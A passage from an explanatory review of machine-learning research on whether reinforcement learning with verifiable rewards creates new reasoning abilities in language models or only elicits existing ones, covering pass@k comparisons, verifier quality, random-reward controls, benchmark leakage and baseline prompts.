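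Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the selected answers for four combinations of model and task that had looked promising. Compared with the starting model's greedy decoding, accuracy rose by 19% for Phi3.5-Mini on the MATH benchmark, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on grade-school mathematics. For Mistral-7B on MATH, it rose by 9%, with a wide margin of error. The researchers reported the best version from each training run. If they chose it by accuracy, the answer key influenced even these results.

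### The gap between generating and verifying

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how well models select among their own answers. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers a model approves minus the accuracy of all its answers. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are right, and it approves 50 answers, of which 30 are right. Accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, a gap of 20 points. The relative gap divides this by the 60 points the model could have gained, which gives one third.

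Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers per question. The smallest models had no useful gap on mathematics, even though they answered some questions correctly. Among the larger models, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute when the model reasoned before scoring an answer. Sudoku on a 4-by-4 grid is far easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models benefited from checking their own answers. Qwen-2 72B was right in 9% of all its attempts and in 26% of those it approved. Song and colleagues used the filtering thresholds that worked best, and finding those takes an answer key, so a model working alone might do worse.

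Training models on the approved answers and repeating the process reduced the gap almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models became more likely to succeed within a few attempts but less likely to succeed within many. This is what one would expect from a loop that uses up what the model can already recognise and sometimes settles on a wrong answer.

On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model tested. Song and colleagues suggested that a model that can't recall a fact can't verify it either. In a later study that complicates this, *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight models on sentences about invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was correct before they could produce the answer. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they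 lost the ability to produce answers before they lost the ability to judge them.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash by asking about closing share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor verify answers about poorly documented events. They could verify but not recall answers about somewhat better documented events, and could do both when events were well documented.

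The two findings are compatible because the candidate answers came from different places. Song and colleagues asked models to judge their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the answers to be judged. In a closed loop, a model can't select a drug name that it would recognise but never generates. A list of drug names from outside the loop would fix that.

### What computation alone can add

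The data-processing inequality ignores computing time. To an observer with unlimited computing power, the rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so a program that learns to play well gains no information by this measure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a defect in the usual measures of information. AlphaZero started from rules that fit in a short program and ended with megabytes of useful structure in its network.

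Their alternative, epiplexity, measures the structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract from data. Among all programs *P* that run within a time limit *T* and assign probabilities to the data *X*, they choose the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

Here |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the number of bits still needed to describe the data with the program's help. For the best program, |*P*| is the epiplexity and the second term is the part of the data that looks random to this observer. One practical estimate of epiplexity adds up how much worse the model predicts each piece of data during training than at the end, much like the measure by Donoway and colleagues in the previous section.

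Finzi and colleagues demonstrate the idea with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits can specify any such rule. The researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, which the models learned quickly. The models made no progress on rule 30, because its output looks random to anyone who can't run all the steps. They kept improving on rule 54, the rule with high epiplexity, as training went on. The three programs are almost identical and do the same amount of computing, but only rule 54 produced much for a model to learn.

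This is the best theoretical case that a loop can create competence from very little outside information. It also explains why a short list of outside inputs does not prove that a gain came from elicitation. A set of rules or a proof assistant is a small input, but a loop can query it millions of times and store the results. Epiplexity doesn't show that a particular loop has done so, and Finzi and colleagues stress that it measures how much structure is learned, whether or not that structure helps with a given task.

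### Counting the bits in a reward

The information in a pass/fail reward is easy to calculate. If a fraction *p* of answers pass, each result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. As *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows, this reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the answers pass, and falls to 0.81 bits when two in eight pass and 0.54 when one in eight does. If only 1% pass, it is about 0.08 bits, because nearly every result is the failure one would have predicted.

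A training run with 16,000 rollouts therefore receives at most 16,000 bits from its rewards, or 2 kilobytes. At a pass rate of 1%, it receives about 1,300 bits, or roughly 160 bytes. The total is still small for larger runs. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, puts it at 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model.

Thinking Machines used this calculation to predict that reinforcement learning would need very few adjustable parameters. They froze Llama-3.1-8B and trained a small add-on with about 3 million parameters, using about 320,000 rollouts on mathematics problems. Training the add-on worked as well as training all 8 billion parameters.

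The bit count limits how many arbitrary facts a reward can teach. A random ten-digit telephone number contains about 33 bits, so 16,000 pass/fail results could convey at most 480 numbers, and only about 40 at a pass rate of 1%. In practice the model would learn almost none, since it would hardly ever guess a number correctly.

The number of bits the loop adds from outside does not limit how much a score can improve. Twenty bits are enough to pick one method out of a million that the model can already carry out, and a better method might help with every problem in a subject. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that pretraining supplies far more bits, but most of them concern the wording of text, while every bit of reward concerns success at the task. On this view, reinforcement learning works when the needed change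 is only a few bits away from the starting model, and it could never teach a language from scratch.

The calculation also doesn't cover information that enters by routes other than the reward, such as the text of the problems, a hint or a compiler's error message, each of which can carry many more bits. It also omits the results of computation, for the reasons Finzi and colleagues give. A low bit count is therefore good evidence that a loop added few new facts, but weak evidence about whether it created a new skill.

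### How the quality of the checker changes the gain

A list of outside inputs shows what could have contributed to a gain, and researchers can test an input's contribution by changing only that input and running the loop again. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, using loops that train a model on programs it wrote.

In one loop, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote small video games from short descriptions. The outside inputs were the descriptions, 111 reference games that stayed in the training data throughout, and a game engine that checked the model's games. On types of game kept out of training, 8.8% of the starting model's games launched without errors. The rate rose to 13.6% after one round of training on 67 of its own games that launched cleanly, and to 42.2% after three rounds.

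Zhou and colleagues then repeated the first round with a lenient check that accepted 887 of 888 games, most of them broken. The rate stayed at 8.6%. When they added 67 copies of reference games instead of the model's own games, the rate fell to 5.6%. So the reference games alone do not explain the gain, which depended on the strict check.

A second experiment varied the checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. It used a 4-billion-parameter model that solved 20.4% of a set of programming problems before training. The researchers trained the model on 1,300 of its own solutions, replacing some correct solutions with incorrect ones while keeping the training problems and the number of solutions fixed. The table gives the average over 23 repetitions.

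| Share of accepted solutions that were correct | Gain on 470 unseen problems (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 |
| 75% | 5.37 |
| 50% | 3.59 |
| 25% | 1.89 |

The gain was almost exactly proportional to the checker's precision, the share of accepted solutions that were correct. Rejecting correct solutions did much less harm than accepting wrong ones. Hiding three quarters of the correct solutions to each problem, while keeping the training set the same size, barely changed the gain. When a quarter of the accepted solutions were wrong, the gain shrank by 1.6 points. Drawing four times as many samples added 1.6 points with a strict checker, but no measurable amount with one that accepted partly correct programs.

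Rejecting correct answers is harmless when it only removes them from the data, but it may do harm in reinforcement learning, where the model becomes less likely to give a rejected answer. When Zhou and colleagues tested this, a model trained with a checker that failed a quarter of the correct answers had a true success rate of 0.61 on its training problems, compared with 0.70 with an accurate checker.

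These experiments establish that the checker's information caused much of the improvement, but they don't settle whether the loop elicited an ability or created one. Four of the 25 test games never launched in 32 attempts by the starting model. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the starting model would need 25 to 35 attempts at these games to match a single attempt by the final model. The loop seems to have created an ability if the starting model is allowed only one attempt, but probably elicited an existing one if it is allowed several hundred.

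## Measuring what the starting model could already do

With a budget set and the outside inputs listed, the evaluator samples the starting model and counts its successes. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance of success within *k* attempts. Drawing exactly *k* answers gives a noisy estimate, so evaluators draw a larger number *n*, count the *c* correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of *k* from those *n* would include a success:

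$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of selections that contain only wrong answers. Suppose 2 of 256 answers are correct and *k* is 64. The chance that a selection contains neither correct answer is (192/256) × (191/255), or 0.56, so pass@64 is 0.44. Substituting the observed rate of 2/256 for *p* in 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* would give 0.39, and this shortcut underestimates pass@*k* on average. The evaluator repeats the calculation for every problem and averages the results.

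The comparison between two models can reverse as *k* grows. Suppose a starting model solves each problem on 5% of attempts, while the trained model solves 70% of the problems on 90% of attempts and never solves the rest. On a single attempt, the trained model scores 0.63 and the starting model 0.05. With 64 attempts, the starting model scores 0.96 and the trained model 0.70. The starting model overtakes the trained one at about 24 attempts. The trained model is the better choice for a single answer, but it can no longer solve 30% of the problems.

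### The crossing curves

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this crossing in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, the study compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained by RLVR. The six benchmarks ran from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition. The study gave both models in each pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and the same sampling settings, and drew between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem, depending on the benchmark.

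The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, the 32B starting model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. A model trained with a stronger recipe led by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024, but that lead also disappeared as the number of attempts grew. The same pattern appeared in the programming and visual tests, where most of the starting models already had some fine-tuning.

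The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had not. On AIME 2024, the 7B starting model solved 23 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a group of about 50 programming problems, another model solved one new problem after training but no longer solved four that it had solved before.

To see whether the trained model's reasoning was new, Yue and colleagues measured its perplexity under the starting model. For an answer *y* of *T* tokens,

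$$\text{PPL} = p(y \mid x)^{-1/T}$$

where *p* is the starting model's probability for the whole answer. A low value means that the starting model finds the tokens, on average, easy to predict. The trained model's answers had perplexities like those of the starting model's own most typical answers. This is weak evidence. It comes from two AIME problems with 16 answers from each model, and an average over tokens can hide a decisive step. One token with a probability of one in a thousand raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by less than 1%, yet it makes the whole answer a thousand times rarer.

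Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned from long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, and its pass@k curve stayed above the starting model's throughout. So pass@k can detect an expansion. The comparison doesn't isolate the training method, though, because the teacher's solutions contained much more outside information than a pass/fail reward does.

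The size of the starting model's lead at many attempts depends on the training run. When Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms, single-attempt accuracy on unseen competition problems rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%. Given 256 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 69.1% and the trained models solved nearly the same share, between 67.0% and 69.7%. The gap widened with longer training under GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer against the average of a group of answers to the same question. The GRPO model's score at 256 attempts fell from 68.3% at step 150 to 63.9% at step 450, while its single-attempt accuracy rose by another 3 points.

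A newer model shows the same near-tie. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and sampled 512 answers to each of 120 AIME problems from the model before and after training. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scored 19.8% and the starting model 10.3%. With 256 attempts, the trained model scored 61.4% and the starting model 61.6%.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting model limits what current RLVR can achieve. Their data support the narrower claim that these runs added almost nothing to what the starting model could already do within a few hundred attempts.

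### Gains and losses, question by question

Training can change which problems a model solves without changing its average score. In one language test, Wu and colleagues found that a starting model and its trained version each solved 12 questions, but only 10 were the same. They therefore recorded, for every question, whether each model solved it at least once. The table gives their counts for four models trained by reinforcement learning, with between 1,024 and 8,192 answers per question. One of the four, ProRL, was trained for an unusually long time.

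| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |

Some of these gains and losses are luck. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, a run of 8,192 attempts will include a correct solution 63% of the time, so two runs of the same model would get different results on that question nearly half the time. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses, and for ProRL the losses are more than three times the gains.

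In theory, reweighting should not cause these losses. The ideal update never makes a correct answer less likely, and Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k then cannot fall for any question at any *k*. Real training must therefore differ from the ideal, perhaps because it scores only the answers it samples, or because changes made for one question affect others.

Another experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single mathematics dataset, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning. On Minerva, the reinforcement learning model solved 40.8% of problems in one attempt, and the fine-tuned model solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the reinforcement learning model solved 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for the fine-tuned model and 63.2% for the untrained model. Across six benchmarks, fine-tuning caused no net loss of coverage on any, while reinforcement learning reduced coverage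 on four. As with distillation, fine-tuning gave the model more to copy than reinforcement learning did.

### Where the lost solutions went

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) traced the losses to a particular point in the answer. They used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A program can list every solution, so they could measure what share of them a model ever found. They trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning and, at several stages of training, drew 320 answers to each of 150 unseen puzzles.

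Between steps 50 and 275, single-attempt accuracy rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of all solutions found fell from 33.7% to 11.1% and pass@256 from 59.6% to 38.5%. The step-275 model missed 33 of the puzzles solved at step 50, even with 2,048 attempts at each.

Whether the model gained or lost ability here depends on the starting point used for comparison. Before any training, it wrote fewer than 3% of its answers in a valid format and had a pass@256 of 22.8%, so Zhou and Li measured the losses from step 50, by which point it had learned the format. The finished model could solve more puzzles than the untrained model but fewer than the model at step 50.

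They then gave the model the first number and operator of a solution, such as "4 ×". At step 275, it completed a solution with that beginning 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the hint. Choosing continuations at random would succeed about 7% of the time, so the hint alone does not explain the result. The model had also used 28 beginnings at step 50 that it never used in 320 answers at step 275. When given these beginnings, the later model succeeded 52.9% of the time, about as often as the earlier one, so it could still complete solutions that it no longer started on its own.

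A plausible cause is that reinforcement learning rewards only what the model samples. A beginning that does slightly worse early on becomes rarer and gets fewer chances to earn a reward, so it becomes rarer still.

Results are harder to interpret in ordinary mathematics, since a model may still have hundreds of tokens to write after its first calculation. Zhou and Li still found that a trained model could often finish a solution from a first calculation that its starting model had used but that it no longer used itself. From these calculations, it reached valid solutions 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Reinforcement learning also does not always narrow a model. OLMo-3 7B's pass@64 rose from 78.1% to 82.8% over successive stages of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, with little loss of variety in the first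 calculation.

A fall in pass@k is poor evidence that training destroyed a competence, because different prompts can still recover some of the "lost" solutions. Similarly, the starting model may fail under one prompt because it didn't find a good first step, so that failure doesn't show that it lacks the competence.

### Lucky guesses and valid reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would be right once in a thousand tries on average, so it would have a 64% chance of guessing the answer to any given problem at least once in 1,024 tries. A language model can do better by ruling out implausible numbers. Lucky guesses might therefore account for much of the starting model's high score at large *k*.

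Programming tests are one answer to the objection, since a program almost never passes a full set of unit tests by luck. Yue and colleagues saw the curves cross on those tests too. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a fraction τ of the answers are correct. In the invented example above, a threshold of 1% excludes blind guessing and leaves the starting model ahead, by 100% of the problems to 70%. With a threshold of 10%, none of the starting model's problems count as solved. The evaluator therefore still has to decide how rare correct answers can be for a problem to count.

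*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if the chain of thought that leads to it is also correct and complete. The researchers applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. There were too many solutions for people to read, so an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each one several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

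The starting model again caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, but on the stricter measure the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result matters more because that competition took place after the starting model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The two models differed little on MATH500 and AMC23, another competition set, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

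They also explain why a reward for right answers should favour sound reasoning. Suppose a fraction *p* of the sampled answers contain valid reasoning, which reaches the right answer with probability α, while flawed reasoning does so with a lower probability β. The average reward is *p*α + (1 − *p*)β. Valid reasoning therefore beats the average by (1 − *p*)(α − β), and flawed reasoning falls short of it by *p*(α − β). With *p* = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the average is 0.42, and valid reasoning scores 0.48 higher. GRPO then makes valid reasoning more common, even though no one has checked the reasoning itself. But this argument requires some valid reasoning in the sample to begin with, so it describes elicitation at least as well as creation.

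Yue and colleagues had anticipated the guessing objection, so they read solutions to the hardest problems each model solved, those with an accuracy below 5%. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes get right without any reasoning. The starting model then had a valid solution for five of six problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) likewise reports that, in a manually inspected random sample, valid reasoning supported most correct answers, especially at larger *k*.

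These samples are small, but a person read them. With an automatic judge, false acceptances become more likely as *k* grows. If the judge accepts 1 in 100 flawed solutions, and a model produces 100 flawed solutions that end in the right number, the judge will probably pass at least one. It might also reject terse but sound reasoning, which would count against a starting model that writes short answers.

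*Steepest Paths First* (2026) checked its judge for bias against short answers by testing it on easier problems and comparing it with a second judge. In one comparison that counted only answers of up to 8,192 tokens, pass@256 was 90.4% for the starting model and 90.8% for the trained model. On 50 hard problems where the reasoning also had to be valid, the starting model solved 23 (46%) within 192 attempts and the trained model solved 28 (56%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

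I conclude only that guessing inflates the starting model's score on hard problems with short numerical answers, and that the trained model's advantage on those problems is probably larger than pass@k suggests. In the solutions read by hand, starting models still reasoned their way to answers that single attempts almost always miss.

### Prompts, temperature and small benchmarks

A poor prompt can make a starting model look less able than it is. Zhang and colleagues made Qwen3-4B-Base begin every answer with "Alright", the word the trained model usually starts with, and changed nothing else. Single-attempt accuracy on the 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning, and pass@16 rose from 30% to 35%.

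The checker can also make the comparison unfair. Wu and colleagues found that starting models often wrote a correct answer in a form that the checker rejected, such as "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" where it expected only the right-hand side. They clarified the instructions and rewrote the code that extracts answers. Without these changes, a model that had only learned the expected format would have appeared to gain a new ability.

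Temperature matters more as *k* grows. At a temperature of zero, all 64 answers are the same and pass@64 equals pass@1. If the temperature is too high, the answers become incoherent. Yue and colleagues found that the starting model's performance dropped above a temperature of 1, while the trained model's was fairly stable. At the same temperature, a trained model's answers also vary less, so it benefits less from extra attempts. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was about as varied as the starting model's, its performance improved a little at large *k* but stayed below the starting model's. A fair test involves trying several temperatures for each model on problems separate from those used for the reported results.

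Some benchmarks leave little room to show expansion. Yue and colleagues' 7B starting model solved 96.2% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, so training could add at most 19 problems. Small benchmarks are also noisy. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one lucky answer raises the score by more than 3 points.

A model that fails all 128 attempts at a problem may still be able to solve it. Its success rate could be as high as 2.3% (the 95% upper confidence bound), which would give it a 99.75% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Pooling problems gives a tighter bound on the average. If the model fails all 128 attempts at each of 100 problems, its average success rate is below about 0.023% at the same confidence level, although its rate on one or two of them could still be well above that.

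### Sampling the answers a model rates highly

Pass@k depends on a checker to pick out a correct answer among many. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) instead measures what a starting model can do when it must give a single answer without outside help in choosing it. Karan and Du reason that if reinforcement learning mostly sharpens the starting model, then sampling from a sharpened version of that model should give similar results without training.

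The experiments use power sampling, which draws complete answers in proportion to *p*(*y*)^α, with α = 4. This is the distribution that the previous section derived for training on the model's own log-probability, with β set to one third. Lowering the temperature instead sharpens the choice of each token without regard to what follows. In the earlier example, where word A is likelier than word B but the most probable answer starts with B, sampling at a temperature of 1/4 picks A 84% of the time, while power sampling picks B 94% of the time.

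No program can add up *p*(*y*)^α over all possible answers, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and replaces the old version *y* with the new version *y*′ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{p(y')}{p(y)}\right)^{\alpha}\frac{q(y \mid y')}{q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

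Here *q* is the probability of proposing one version from the other, and it corrects for the rewriting step being more likely to propose some versions than others. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block. On MATH500, the procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The table shows single-answer accuracy in percent. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and GPQA is a multiple-choice science test. The reinforcement learning used GRPO on mathematics problems only.

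| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

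On MATH500, power sampling recovers 87% of the gain that reinforcement learning gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its results look even better for Phi, mainly because training barely changed Phi's mathematics score and lowered its programming score.

Low temperature alone recovers 67% of the Qwen gain on MATH500, so much of the apparent effect of training comes from comparing the trained model with a starting model sampled at an unfavourable temperature. Power sampling closes 61% of the gap that remains. Zhang and colleagues used a baseline sampled at temperature 0.6 and found that power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain on MATH500 for three other pairs of models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, power sampling solved slightly fewer problems than ordinary sampling over eight runs, 400 against 408, so its higher accuracy came from greater consistency on problems the model could already solve.

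Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain on AIME, partly because they ran the sampler with its original settings on much longer answers. The share of answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition roughly doubled. *Power-SMC* (2026) presents a sampler for the same distribution that is 7 to 40 times faster, which makes larger tests practical, but a better sampler can only find the answers to which the model assigns the highest probability. On hard problems, those answers may be wrong even when the model can produce a right one. For example, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 61.6% of the same AIME problems within 256 ordinary attempts, given a checker to identify the correct solutions.

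## Checking what the training changed

A model's score can rise after training without the model gaining a new or more reliable ability. The trained model may format its answers the way the grader expects, or recall test problems that appeared in its pretraining data. The starting model may have scored badly only because of a poor prompt. Pass@k does not rule these causes out, since a model that solves a problem within 64 attempts may have recalled a leaked answer instead of working it out.

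| Other cause of the gain | How it shows | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Most of the gain comes early, from answers the grader can now read | Grade every answer twice, once ignoring format |
| Weak baseline | The starting model scores below other published results for it | Give the starting model its best prompt, sampling settings and a few worked examples |
| Memory | The gain is large on old benchmarks and small on new ones | Test on problems newer than the pretraining data |
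| Habits that almost any training strengthens | The score rises even when the reward carries no information | Train again with random rewards, and repeat on a second model family |

### Random and wrong rewards

A random-reward run replaces the checker with a coin toss, which carries no information about which answers are right, so any gain must come from the model, the problems or the training algorithm. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Spurious Rewards* on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 percentage points, and rewarding by coin toss raised it by 21.4. Rewarding answers that matched a known wrong answer added 24.1 points, and rewarding anything in the answer box added 13.8. Without these extra runs, an evaluator would have credited the checker with the full 29.1 points.

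The researchers then trained eight more models. Random and wrong rewards nearly always left the scores of Llama and OLMo models flat or lowered them, so the effect depended on something particular to Qwen.

The training may have strengthened a habit from pretraining, that of writing code to solve problems. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH500 answers, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random, wrong or format-only rewards made the model write code more often, and with random rewards, code eventually appeared in 95.6% of answers. On average, 58.3% of the gain in accuracy came from problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code.

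Much of this improvement required no training. When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the starting model's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Correct rewards seem to have done something more. With them, the model used code more often at first, then less often as its answers in ordinary language improved. They also produced clearly higher scores than the other rewards on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

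Researchers still disagree about why random rewards would strengthen a model's habits. Because GRPO scores answers relative to their group, random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping, a limit on how far one round of updates can move a probability, upsets this balance. With a typical setting, once a token's probability has risen by a fifth, clipping blocks further pushes upward but still allows pushes downward, and the reverse applies once the probability has fallen by a fifth.

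Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, compare the effect of clipping on two tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach either clipping limit, 0.4 or 0.6, so the two effects roughly cancel. A token at 0.85 can reach its lower limit of 0.68 but not its upper limit of 1.02, because no probability can exceed 1. Only the upward correction applies, so the model becomes more likely to do what it already favoured. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain over 650 steps, though some runs improved by chance.

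Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the clipping bias is too small to be a useful signal. They report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. They argue that random rewards harm a stronger model less because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

### Leaked test problems

Memorization is another possible source of the Qwen gains. Wu and colleagues gave models only the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama3.1-8B in 3.8%. Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished problems. On a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, it completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

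Leaks also affect pass@k comparisons, because a starting model that has memorised a solution will probably produce it given enough attempts. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the starting models in the study by Yue and colleagues, completed 21.2% of the truncated problems from MATH500 and 13.3% from AIME 2024. But it completed only 0.4% from Minerva, where a larger Qwen2.5 starting model still overtook its trained version. Leaks are therefore unlikely to explain every case in which the starting model caught up.

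To get problems that could not have leaked, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that combines random numbers into arithmetic expressions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of the same length, either five or ten steps, and tested it on 300 others. Because the correct answers often had many decimal places, the reward for correctness increased gradually as the model's answer got closer. The model improved steadily with this reward. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards, which favoured wrong answers, quickly ruined the model's performance.

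With correct rewards, the model passed the best score that the starting model reached in 16 attempts per problem. Judged by 16 attempts, that would count as new competence, although 16 is a small number. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to chaining single calculations that the model could already do accurately. They conclude that leaks caused the random-reward gains on MATH500, but their experiment changed the task as well as removing the leaks, so it can't fully separate the effect of memory from that of other habits, such as writing code.

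Later experiments suggest that leaks are only part of the explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a series of checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo-2-7B on synthetic grade-school problems. A checkpoint from the end of the main pretraining stage gained 79.5 points on average with correct rewards but only 4.3 with random ones. Another checkpoint, already trained on 5 billion more tokens from a curated, more task-focused collection, gained 26.8 points on average with random rewards, mostly because four of its eight runs rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average change with random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

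Mao and colleagues also trained the two neighbouring checkpoints on the same answers, with the same coin tosses deciding the rewards. With one set of answers, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. With the other set, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for this difference, because the same wrong answers were rewarded in both cases.

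Some of the most striking results for random rewards are from the best of many runs. One run reached 80.0%, in a group whose average gain was 4.5 points. Picking out that run requires an answer key, so the averages better measure what random rewards do by themselves. Single runs also vary so much that a random-reward control needs several repetitions to be useful.

Mao and colleagues did not measure pass@k, and they leave open whether the training brought existing skills together or only taught the model to choose its words more reliably. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the research on faulty rewards, also treats the cause as unsettled, since the studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings. Shao and colleagues warn in the February 2026 revision of their abstract that random rewards can give Qwen models large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

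### Understated starting scores

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning against official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers had reported much lower starting scores. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model had in the standardised tests.

*Spurious Rewards* was one of the seven. It reported a starting score of 49.4% on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while a standardised evaluation found about 64%. Measured from 64%, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to about 7, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to about 14. These smaller gains are rough, because a better test setup might have raised the trained models' scores too. Chandak and colleagues compared published results and did not run the original and trained models under the same conditions.

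Experiments that changed only the prompt support their suspicion. Wu and colleagues removed the chat template, a set of markers around the user's message that base models do not normally see in pretraining. This raised the starting model's score, and much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning was a return to that higher level. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web page by the *Spurious Rewards* team, describes a meaningless prompt that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training.

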